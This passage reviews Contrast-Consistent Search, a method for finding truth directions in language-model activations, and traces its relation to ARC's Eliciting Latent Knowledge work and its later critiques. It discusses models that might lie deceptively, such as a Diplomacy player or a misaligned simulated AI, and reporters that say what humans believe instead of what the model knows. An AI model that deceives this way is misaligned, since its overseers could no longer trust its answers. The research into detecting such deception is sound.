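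Burns and colleagues sketch a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" in group A and "Paris is in Australia" in group B. If the grouping is right, one of these statements is true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and Paris is in Australia" must be false, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the false group. The same two statements joined by "or" must be true and should go in the other group. Negation can't provide this information because it treats true and false symmetrically, whereas "and" does not.

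They suggested this only as a possibility in principle, for models that can evaluate conjunctions. In the 2023 workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang applied the idea, using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

For the fix to work, a probe trained on simple statements must also work on compound ones. A forum post, *ccs on compound sentences*, gives results for two larger models on statements drawn from TruthfulQA. On Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple statements scored 75.9% on simple statements, 74.8% on pairs joined by "and", and 63.8% on pairs joined by "or". On Llama 3 70B, the scores were 75.9%, 75.0% and 61.0%. The fix therefore looks more usable with "and" than with "or". The post suggests the models may have scored lower on "or" because the word is ambiguous about whether both parts can be true.

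These figures may not test the orientation, however. Random probes in the same experiments scored between 55% and 65%, which suggests that the experiments again used the better orientation for each kind of statement. If so, a probe could score well on conjunctions even if it grouped false conjunctions with true simple statements, and the fix would then choose the wrong orientation. The fix would also work equally well for any other property that combines the way truth does, such as what a particular person believes.

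### Results on the models of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all published between 2019 and 2021. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and don't normally generate text. Only GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, works like the Llama models, predicting each token from the ones before it.

The ten datasets covered the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news and encyclopedia articles, whether one text implies or answers another, the more likely ending of a short story or cause of an event, yes-no questions about a passage, and physical common sense. Each contributed 1,000 examples, except one that had only 500, and the two answers were equally common. The CCS probes were trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest. Each dataset had about nine prompts so that the results would not depend on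 one wording.

The baseline was calibrated zero-shot answering, which shifts the cut-off to balance the two answers. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions zero-shot, so Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned them on a separate dataset about whether one sentence implies another. The figures are average accuracies in per cent. The mean leaves out T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions.

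| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the calibrated baseline by 4 points on average and fell 12.5 points short of the ceiling. Without calibration, the baseline averaged 62.8%, which would have made the lead look twice as large. Most of the lead comes from T5, where CCS was ahead by 12.7 points. On the other four models, the lead averaged less than 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than zero-shot. With 3,800 distinct test questions, the 4-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of questions, but with only five models, it depends heavily on which models are included.

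The more surprising result was that CCS came close to the baseline at all. The probe was trained without correct answers or the model's outputs, yet it classified most examples correctly. Its accuracy also varied less between prompts, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. CCS often needed little data, sometimes only a single contrast pair. A simpler method, PCA on contrast differences, did nearly as well.

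CCS scored 61.7% on GPT-J, its lowest score on any of the six models, although the supervised probe reached 78.1%. This result matters because the leading chatbots that followed, like GPT-J, generate text one token after another. Bashkansky and colleagues set out to explain why CCS performs poorly on such models, and reported that they could improve its performance.

### Transfer between tasks

A probe trained on one dataset might learn something peculiar to it, such as which of two labels is usually correct. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. On most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the dataset itself. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the activations for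 right and wrong answers differ most clearly on easy tasks, so such tasks would be good for training. They conclude that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find it.

The transfer was less complete than it sounds. They subtracted the group means separately for each dataset, so the probe used unlabelled examples from the new task. They also scored each test set both ways, so the probe's orientation could differ between datasets. A probe that gave high scores to true statements about reviews and to false statements about news could still count as having transferred.

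All ten datasets also consist of questions that people can answer, so ARC's direct translator and human simulator would transfer equally well across them. The results show that these models have a direction related to correct answers and that CCS can often find it without labels. They can't show whether that direction represents what the model knows or what a person would say.

Burns and colleagues also considered whether CCS might only recover what the model's outputs already contain. On T5 and UnifiedQA, activations from middle layers gave higher accuracy than those from the last layer, which is closest to the output. They also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words, whose output mostly repeats its input when no word is hidden. They placed the answer in the middle of the text instead of at the end, so the output at the last token should contain little information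 about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this model. This is good evidence that activations can hold more usable information than the outputs do, though it comes from one model and one easy task.

### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues also put seven questions with absurd answers in front of each prompt, hoping that a model would imitate the false answers even if it had the right information. The answers claimed, for instance, that people in the United States live for 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon.

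On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Zero-shot accuracy changed little on the other models, rising from 56.0% to 59.2% on GPT-J and changing by less than 3 points on the remaining four. On DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than zero-shot answering did, 3.1 points compared with 0.8. The claim that CCS stays accurate when a prompt leads the model to answer wrongly therefore depends mainly on the UnifiedQA result.

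Even there, it is doubtful that the prefix worked by misleading the model. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with *correct* answers had similar effects. The prefix may have lowered accuracy because it made the prompt unlike anything in the model's training. Without the prefix, the two tokens UnifiedQA rated most likely after a film review were the labels "positive" and "negative". With it, the labels became less likely and irrelevant tokens rose to the top, many of them numbers, which also appear as answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. But a number isn't really a false answer to whether a review is positive. The prefix seems instead to have made the model worse at producing the right kind of answer, and that would have less effect on a probe that reads activations directly.

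The result also depended on which activations the probe used. The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which Burns and colleagues chose because CCS generally reached a lower loss there. With decoder activations, the prefix reduced CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. The researchers infer that intermediate layers are more robust because they are less closely tied to the output. Someone using CCS on a model they distrusted would need to know which layers were robust.

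Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that actively lie or deceive, because they knew of no existing way to set up such a test. They gave the example of a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can gain by lying to one another. Such a model might learn to lie convincingly while still representing internally that it was lying. They proposed lie detection as a good stress test for CCS, but warned that the method might need changes to ensure it recovered whether a statement was true rather than what the model said.

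## The written record of contact between the two lines

ARC and Burns both want a model's answers to questions that people can't check, and both expect a model to know more than it outputs. Their agreement would be some reason to believe these views if they had reached them separately, but much less if Burns had taken them from ARC's report. The published documents show that Burns knew the report, and had talked to its first author, by the time the CCS paper was finished. The documents trace the method to other research, much of it older than the report.

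### The dates

ARC announced its report on 14 December 2021 and ran its contests early in 2022. Burns and colleagues submitted their paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, which accepted it for its 2023 meeting. Abstracts were due by 21 September 2022 and full papers by 28 September (ICLR, 2022), so the four authors must have had a complete paper within nine and a half months of ARC's announcement. They released it as a preprint on 7 December 2022, and by 15 December Burns had published a companion post for alignment researchers.

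The start of the project is harder to date. The most useful account is Freethink's *A new AI lie detector reveals their “inner thoughts”*, a magazine article from early 2023 that quotes Burns at length. According to the article, he developed the idea during his doctorate at Berkeley and needed months to make it work. He was in his second year when the preprint appeared, so the idea probably dates from the autumn of 2021 or later. If "months" means nine or fewer, and the work ended with the September submission, it began after ARC's report. But the article gives no starting date, and Burns could also have run some early experiments in the autumn of 2021.

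The paper's text doesn't narrow this down, because Burns and colleagues revised it after September. They thank the anonymous reviewers, who saw the paper only after submission, and they cite a Diplomacy-playing system that researchers at Meta published in November. They may have written the sentences about ELK before or after submission. Their reference list also misdates ARC's report to 2022, which makes the gap between the two works look shorter than it was.

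### What the paper and the post acknowledge

Burns and colleagues discuss ELK in three sentences at the end of their section on related work. They mention it after proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, two of which Christiano co-wrote in 2018, and present it as a new framing of the same issue. They say that ELK, like their own project, is about getting knowledge out of models even when humans can't evaluate that knowledge. But ARC treats this as a theoretical, worst-case problem, while Burns and colleagues treat it as an empirical problem on which researchers can make progress with current models.

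According to the acknowledgements, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, provided resources and suggested experiments early in the project. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led ARC's work on evaluating models, discussed the "longer-term impacts of this work" with the authors. This wording suggests that the conversations with ARC were about what the method might be useful for and took place after the work already existed, though people don't always word acknowledgements precisely. Burns also held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra was working when she co-wrote the ELK report. He evidently belonged to the same small community as ARC, but the fellowship isn't evidence of where the idea came from.

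Burns (2022) says more about ELK in the companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He writes that his problem is in many ways similar to ELK, but that he is happy to study it without requiring a method that works in the worst case. He worries that much theoretical work on alignment is either ungrounded or intractable. He would rather exploit whatever convenient structure real networks turn out to have, and he suspects that doing so may even be necessary.

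In a footnote, he says he has no strong philosophical commitments about what honesty in a model means, but would more or less accept ELK's definition if a reader wants something concrete. His own pragmatic test is whether it would basically be fine if people acted as though the model's answers were true. Accepting ELK's definition doesn't commit him to much, since ARC relies on clear-cut cases and has no formal account of what a model knows.

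Another footnote credits Barnes with an idea for telling a model's own beliefs apart from what it thinks humans believe. On questions too hard for any human, a feature that represents human opinion should give roughly even odds, while one that represents the model's beliefs should give a confident answer. This is the only technical idea in the post that Burns attributes to anyone at ARC, and CCS doesn't use it. It would apply after a search had found several candidate features. At the end of the post, Burns thanks Barnes, Christiano and Steinhardt for "many helpful discussions", without limiting these to long-term impact.

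The difference between the two documents is hard to interpret because they had different audiences. The paper was for a machine-learning conference, where a reviewer might never have heard of ELK. Burns and colleagues gave it keywords such as "AI alignment", "honesty" and "interpretability", but did not include ELK among them. The post was for alignment researchers, who would have wondered about ELK immediately. So the short passage in the paper may understate ARC's influence, and the comparison in the post may overstate it.

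### Where the method came from

ARC doesn't appear in Freethink's account of how Burns arrived at CCS. The account starts from the familiar observation that inputs which are alike in some respect often lie close together in a neural network's activations. Burns wondered whether true and false statements might form two such clusters. He first wrote an algorithm to look for clusters in unlabelled activations, but the search was too unfocused to work. He then thought of a special property of truth that he could look for, which is that if a statement is true, its negation is false. He told Freethink that many details still had to be right before the results were any better than random.

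Burns began with clusters and brought in consistency to narrow the search. If he had started from ARC's report, we might expect him to have begun with the two reporters and looked for something that separates them. The published paper retains something of his first attempt, since it also tests two simpler methods that cluster the differences between paired activations. But the absence of ARC from the article is weak evidence, because Burns told this story later to a journalist who was writing for general readers and had good reason to leave out a technical report.

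Burns describes the sources of his intuition more fully in the post. One is the arithmetic of word embeddings, in which each word is a list of numbers and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Another is that language models represent the sentiment of a text in a similarly simple way. He also points out that a linear probe on the activations of image networks trained without category labels can classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with high accuracy.

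The image networks are probably the closest precedent. Like a language model that represents truth, they organise their activations by a property that nobody labelled for them, and a linear probe can recover it. However, researchers use labels to fit the probe to image networks, while CCS tries to fit one without labels. Burns says that until he had the results, he wasn't sure anyone could classify statements from unlabelled activations better than chance.

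He also thinks alignment researchers underrate this way of looking at networks and had not seriously considered unsupervised methods because the task seemed impossible. He evidently saw himself as bringing an outside perspective to alignment research.

Logical consistency, the other ingredient of CCS, also had precedents outside ARC. Burns and colleagues name two works from 2022 as particularly relevant. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung and colleagues have a model write explanations for and against a statement, then explanations of those explanations, and choose the truth values that best satisfy the logical relations among them. Zhou and colleagues train a model to give consistent answers to different wordings of the same question. Burns and colleagues object that such methods still start from the model's outputs, which reflect its training to imitate people. CCS instead applies a similar constraint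 to a linear probe on the model's activations.

Burns could still have picked up the general idea of a consistency check from ARC's report or its contest rules. He is less likely to have found the specific constraint there, since ARC never compares an answer with its negation.

### Three readings of the record

There is little support for the view that Burns arrived at both the problem and the method of CCS without ARC. A draft or talk from before December 2021 would be evidence for it, but none of the documents dates the project that early. Both the paper and the post also discuss ELK, which shows knowledge of ARC's work.

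A weaker version is more plausible, because Burns could have found the problem elsewhere. In their opening paragraphs, Burns and colleagues cite three works on truthful or safe AI that came out in 2021, before ARC's report. One is their source for the claim that a model may learn to output falsehoods that human raters can't detect, a large part of what ARC worried about. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the CCS paper, had also co-written another of the three. An interest in ELK's subject in 2022 therefore doesn't prove that someone got it from ARC.

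CCS could instead have been an attempt to answer ARC's problem with experiments. The paper's title echoes that of ARC's report, the two state the problem in similar ways, and most of the work probably took place while the report and the contests were fresh. But an attempt to answer ARC should have tested whether the method recovers what the model knows or, as ARC feared, what a human would believe. The experiments didn't test this, since people can answer all the questions in the ten datasets. Burns says that the paper "doesn't worry about this problem". ARC's breaker could also have easily rejected CCS, because a human who thinks a statement is true will usually think its negation is false.

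The remaining possibility is that CCS is a separate method that Burns and colleagues described partly in ARC's vocabulary. If so, ELK should appear where they explain the method's purpose, and other research where they explain how it works. The documents are close to this pattern. Burns and colleagues derive CCS from the logic of negation and the structure of activations without referring to ARC, and mention ELK only when comparing their aims with those of others. In the post, ELK appears in the statement of the problem, while the section on intuitions draws on word embeddings and image networks.

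This last reading fits best, although the two lines shared more than vocabulary. Burns wanted to do without labels because he expected human feedback to fail once models know things that people don't, and the same expectation led ARC to ELK. His method looks separate from ARC's work, but whether he took the problem from ARC or from the earlier work he cites is still open. The version of the paper submitted to the conference in September 2022, or any dated notes from the previous autumn, might help answer this.

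### What the two lines had in common

The two lines differ in most of what a researcher working on them would actually do.

| | ARC's work on ELK | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | An imagined predictor with a reporter attached | The activations of six existing language models |
| Standard of success | No conceivable counterexample | Higher accuracy than zero-shot answering on questions with known answers |
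| Use of human labels | People label the scenes they understand, and the reporter learns from these | None for fitting the probe, but labels for balancing the data, choosing the orientation and scoring |
| Main feared failure | A reporter that answers as a human would | In the paper, a probe that reads the final word of the text; in the post, one that reads what a human would say |

Both lines assume that a trained model has knowledge in a sense definite enough for a report to be faithful or unfaithful to it, and that some method can extract this knowledge from the model's internal computation. CCS makes the much stronger assumption that a single direction is enough to do this, whereas ARC's extractor may be a large and complicated reporter. Both lines also deal only with questions that have plain answers.

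Neither line has to deal with a model that disguises its own internals. Burns explicitly assumes that the language model doesn't try to obscure its representations. The basic problem that Christiano and colleagues describe doesn't include a predictor that hides what it knows, since their predictor learns only to forecast sensor readings.

The two lines also describe the same failure under different names. Burns lists the ability to distinguish what a model believes from "what a human would say" among the things the paper does not show. "What a human would say" corresponds to ARC's human simulator. Burns guesses that the language models of 2022 may represent only something very roughly like what a human would say is true, and have no separate belief of their own. If he is right, CCS had nothing else to find in those models, and we would expect it to be accurate on questions that people can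 answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point to Freethink, saying that the network may represent what its training data presents as true rather than what is actually true.

The two versions of the failure have different causes. ARC's human simulator fits the reporter's training data because people labelled that data. CCS has no such labels, so nothing in its loss rewards the probe for copying human judgement. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, and representing what people think can help it predict that text. Its activations may therefore contain a feature for what people think before anyone fits a probe. Leaving out the labels removes only one way of ending up with a human simulator, and possibly not the most important one.

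### How readers joined the two

The CCS paper spread quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and usually pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, called it "very dignified work", and Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI, called it "spectacular". Freethink also reports that Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, responded by offering Burns a job. Burns turned it down at first but changed his mind after Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, personally appealed to him.

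Leike told Freethink that the work excited him because it could succeed where humans don't know what is true, and so might apply to systems smarter than people. ARC wanted a method with this property, but the paper had not tested for it. Burns had written that the paper didn't show that the method could recover superhuman knowledge, and that researchers lacked good ways to test this.

Burns's move to OpenAI has caused some confusion about where CCS came from. The paper lists the authors' affiliations as UC Berkeley and Peking University, and Burns moved only after it came out. But at least one speaker, in a talk on the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, introduced CCS as "a piece of work from OpenAI".

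Researchers also began to use ARC's term, "eliciting latent knowledge", for Burns's kind of research. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds and studies open language models, started a project with that name. On the project's page, the group credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem and says it is building on the work of Burns and his co-authors. EleutherAI's *Interpreting Across Time* sums up the project as eliciting latent knowledge "inside the model's activations".

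This is narrower than what ARC meant, since ARC would have accepted any training method that produced an honest reporter. But people had used the name loosely from early on. Astral Codex Ten had already applied it to a technical report, a contest and a paradigm. One forum user said they filed a discussion of Burns's work under ELK because no other heading was suitable, but they weren't sure whether Christiano meant the concept to be so broad.

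In January 2024, a reader posted a long review beneath Burns's post. The reviewer called CCS a variant of "empirical, average-case" ELK, and guessed that the worst-case problem is very hard and that simple linear probes are unlikely to solve it. In an early draft, the reviewer credited the paper with introducing the idea of unsupervised knowledge discovery. After readers of the draft objected, the reviewer credited the paper only with bringing the idea to a broader audience, but noted that it had introduced the idea to many academics.

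The reviewer had expected CCS to fail, was pleasantly surprised, and gives Burns credit for running the experiments when others were sceptical. But with hindsight, the reviewer finds some of the paper's claims overstated and doesn't think CCS in its original form is a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge. The reviewer thinks better of the post, because Burns explains there what the results do and don't show. For instance, the warning about what a human would say is only in the post.

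Readers who replied to the review tried to explain why the paper had attracted so much attention. One suggested that it benefited from appearing soon after the ELK report, when ELK was still new and exciting and much of the alignment community was working on the insides of models. The same reader thought people had *wanted* the idea to work because it put truth into mathematical form. Another argued that Burns's ideas about alignment had spread much further because many people greatly overrated the experimental results. This reader thought the misconceptions about CCS did more lasting damage than those about other popular papers, probably because the ideas held up.

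## Arguments and proofs about consistency as a mark of knowledge

CCS relies on the claim that truth obeys logical constraints that few other features of a model obey, so a search for consistency should find truth. Its benchmark results can't establish this. If the claim is right, there is some reason to trust CCS on questions that nobody can answer. Burns made the fullest case for the claim in December 2022, but within a year critics had argued that requiring consistency rules out almost no other features.

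### Burns's argument for more capable models

In his companion post, Burns imagines GPT-n, a successor to GPT-3 that learns by predicting text but knows far more than people do. A *truth-like feature* is a property that a model represents and that obeys the logic of truth. What a particular person believes is an example, as long as that person accepts exactly one of each statement and its negation. Burns's argument that something like CCS could recover what GPT-n believes has four premises:

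1. GPT-n represents whether a statement is true, even if no human knows.
2. It consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
3. A search can find all of them.
4. Researchers can then pick out the model's own belief without labels.

To support the idea that GPT-n would represent truth, Burns describes a prompt that lists very hard questions with their correct answers. A good predictor should predict more correct answers, which it can do only if it tracks whether the earlier ones were correct. Burns is less sure what happens without such a prompt. GPT-n might have superhuman knowledge that it never connects to sentences, much as the game-playing program MuZero has concepts with no link to language. He thinks a suitable prompt could fix this by making it plausible that a truthful, superhuman speaker wrote the text.

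Burns expects a model to have few truth-like features because computing more would rarely be useful. On a random question, it may help to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so, but it would rarely help to represent what Bill Gates in particular would think, unless the prompt calls for it. Burns would list the features by repeating the search, each time looking for a direction with a low CCS loss that doesn't correlate with the ones already found.

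He measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. He usually imagines one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, and thinks even ten bits (1,024 candidates) probably wouldn't be very different. He suggests that narrowing the candidates this far may be almost the full problem.

Burns's last step uses the idea he credits to Barnes. Suppose the search has found two features, and researchers apply them to questions too hard for any human. One gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.50, and the other gives 0.97, 0.04 and 0.99. By Barnes's test, the first feature is "what a human would say" and the second is what the model believes.

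This test assumes that people are unsure when they don't know, which is false in the case that worries ARC. When the SmartVault's AI installs a fake diamond by a method no human can follow, a person watching the video is confident that the diamond is safe. Both features would then give confident answers, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

The probe's outputs would also have to reflect how sure the believer is, which the CCS loss doesn't ensure. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to a contrast pair can lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's degree of belief. The probe could therefore give a confident output even when the human feature leans only slightly toward an answer.

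Burns also considers a feature that represents what a misaligned AI system would say, which could be as confident as the feature for the model's own beliefs. The two features would disagree exactly when the misaligned system would lie. If that system has to lie deliberately, the activations involved in simulating it should predict the disagreements better than the activations behind the model's own beliefs do. Burns calls his treatment of this step a very rough sketch.

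### Huben's early reservations

The same month, Huben (2022) questioned in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* whether a model would have only a few truth-like features. GPT models are good at role-play, so a more capable one might represent hundreds of viewpoints, including those of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman banal liberal. These would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted an experiment to confirm it.

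Hundreds of features wouldn't by themselves refute Burns, because picking one out of 300 takes just over eight bits and he was prepared to accept ten. But each bit needs a test that works without labels. Barnes's idea separates believers who know a lot from those who know little, so it can't distinguish hundreds of imagined believers who all know as much as the model.

Huben also doubted that subtracting the group means would always hide the final word of each text. Suppose a feature is +1 for texts ending in "yes" and −1 for those ending in "no", but has the wrong sign 5% of the time. Its mean over the "yes" texts is 0.9, so after the subtraction its value is +0.1 for 95% of those texts and −1.9 for the rest. For the "no" texts, the corresponding values are −0.1 and +1.9. The sign still matches the final word 95% of the time, and a probe with a large enough weight on this feature could recover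 that word. When Huben raised this by email, Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work instead of finding "weirder features like this". Huben accepted the answer, but Levinstein and Herrmann soon found a case in which probes did recover the wording of the text.

### A proof that any yes-or-no property passes

A year after the CCS paper, Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Define a probe that gives the "yes" text $h(q)$ and the "no" text the opposite:

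$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

Substituting these into the two parts of the loss gives

$$\text{consistency} = \left[h(q) - \big(1 - (1 - h(q))\big)\right]^2 = [h(q) - h(q)]^2 = 0,$$

$$\text{confidence} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0.$$

The confidence loss is zero because $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets must be 0. The probe's final answer is the average of its two estimates:

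$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q) + \big(1 - (1 - h(q))\big)\right] = h(q)$$

This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters. The proof assumes only that $h$ is always 0 or 1, so it works for any such property. This is the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues. A probe with a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as we like.

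The probe has to give the two texts of a pair opposite values, and $h$ determines which text gets the high one. If the probe gave both texts the value $h(q)$, a question with an even number of letters would get (1, 1) and a consistency loss of 1. The required combination is an *exclusive or* (XOR). The output is 1 when either the question has an even number of letters or the text ends in "no", but not both.

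Truth is also an XOR. A text is true when either the correct answer is "yes" or the text ends in "no", but not both. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) makes this point about contrast pairs. Researchers can't exclude the unwanted properties by forbidding XORs, because that would also exclude truth.

The first theorem covers probes that are perfectly confident, which real ones never are. The second covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, some other probe gives those answers with the same loss. To construct it, keep the outputs on every question where the original probe already gives the desired answer. On the other questions, replace each output $p$ with $1-p$. Suppose we want a probe that answers "yes" to both of these questions:

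| Question | Original outputs | Original answer | New outputs | New answer | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | (0.9, 0.2) | Yes | (0.9, 0.2) | Yes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Is Paris in Australia? | (0.1, 0.7) | No | (0.9, 0.3) | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The new probe is wrong about Australia, but its loss is no higher. These figures use a corrected confidence loss, which squares the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, so outputs near 1 count as confident in the same way as outputs near 0. With the original loss, the loss on the Australia question would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, so the theorem doesn't strictly hold for CCS as Burns and colleagues published it. But this difference arises only because the original loss favours low outputs. For example, a probe that has to give every text the same probability does best at 0.4. Farquhar and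 colleagues see no reason to want this bias, and it has no evident connection with truth.

### What the theorems leave open

The proofs treat a probe as any function that assigns probabilities to texts. CCS uses a linear probe, and Farquhar and colleagues note that such a probe may be unable to compute the function a proof describes, and that training may not find that function even if the probe can compute it. The probe CCS learns depends on the method's *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution rather than another with the same loss. These could depend on the prompt, the model or the training algorithm, and nobody has a firm argument that they favour knowledge.

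On the training data, the restriction to linear probes excludes very little if activations have many more dimensions than there are examples. Suppose there are $n$ contrast pairs and $d$ numbers per activation. To reproduce a property $h$, the probe needs a positive weighted sum on one text of each pair and a negative sum on the other, which makes $2n$ requirements. It has $d$ weights with which to meet them. Subtracting the means makes the activations in each group add up to zero, so once we know the weighted sums for all but one text in a group, the last one is fixed. That leaves $2n-2$ sums that can vary freely, as long as

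$$2n - 2 \le d$$

and the activations have no other linear dependence. Some set of weights then gives every text the right sign, whatever $h$ is, unless $h$ gives all the questions the same answer. Multiplying the weights by a large number brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

With 4,096 numbers per activation, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this works for up to 2,049 pairs. Burns and colleagues usually had 600 training questions per dataset. With that many questions and dimensions, a linear probe could fit almost any assignment of answers, including one chosen by coin flips.

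Such a probe would have memorised its training pairs, however, and nothing would make its answers consistent on new ones. Researchers can therefore rule out memorised properties by measuring the loss on new contrast pairs. This test doesn't rule out a property that the model represents if the model also represents the XOR of that property with the final word.

It isn't obvious that a model would represent the XOR of two features linearly. If a model represents two yes-or-no features along directions at right angles, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The XOR groups opposite corners together, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so the model would need a third direction for the XOR.

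Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, claimed that a language model that linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even if the model has no obvious use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes experiments that were meant to prove Shah wrong but ended up supporting him. It is still unclear how a model could do this in general, since the number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of features. The post suggests that models might represent XORs by accident, or as a side effect of some useful computation.

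If Shah's claim holds widely, the restriction to linear probes gives little protection even on new questions, because any feature of the questions that the model represents could give CCS a consistent direction. Training can find such directions. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS sometimes learned a random word or a character's opinion instead of the correct answer.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on negated statements

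The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes treat a statement and its negation as opposites. They used Meta's 60-layer model LLaMA-30B and began with a *supervised* method developed by Azaria and Mitchell. This method trains a probe, in this case a small neural network, on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tests it on a topic left out of the training data. The probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

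Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Test statements | Negations in the training data? | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | No | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
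| Negated scientific facts | No | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated scientific facts | Yes | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | No | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | No | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies | Yes | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Without negations in the training data, five of the six scores were below 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" completely would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Training on negations from the other topic, and on the original versions of the test statements, raised the scores only to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that happened to match truth in the training data.

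Levinstein and Herrmann next tried CCS, using each statement and its negation as a contrast pair. They normalised the activations as Burns and colleagues had done, and the probes they reported were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
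| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes learned to recognise negation. They classified nearly every plain statement as true and nearly every negated one as false, although only about half of each were true. At layer 52, the probes were consistent in some other way. Accuracy across all the training runs ranged from 50% to 57%, and it couldn't fall below 50% because each probe is scored in whichever orientation is more accurate. The losses were still close to zero, so consistency was almost no evidence of truth on this data.

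The result is less decisive against CCS as Burns and colleagues used it, with a linear probe on centred activations. Such a probe has the same average weighted sum for plain and negated statements, so it can't rate all the plain ones as true and all the negated ones as false, as a network with a hidden layer can. Levinstein and Herrmann say their other set-ups had similar outcomes, but they give detailed figures only for the network with a hidden layer.

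The layers tested may also have contained little information about truth for CCS to find. They were all near the end of the network, and even supervised probes trained on negations did poorly there. Levinstein and Herrmann chose late layers because they expected a model to process grammar and meaning before truth. Probes might have done better around the middle of LLaMA-30B, as they did in the model that Poulis and colleagues tested.

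### Why more consistency checks may not help

Levinstein and Herrmann don't expect a better normalisation to rescue the approach. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that a statement can have, the laws of probability give

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". If $P$ is "commonly believed", the equation says that the probability that $x$ is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals one. A probe could therefore be perfectly consistent while tracking "true and commonly believed" instead of truth.

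To exploit this equation, a probe would have to treat the two texts of a pair differently, because applying the same property to both doesn't always work. Suppose most people don't know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Then "Canberra is the capital" is true but not commonly believed, and "Canberra is not the capital" is false. Neither is both true and commonly believed, so the two probabilities add to zero. The example therefore resembles the first theorem, whose probes also have to take account of the final word.

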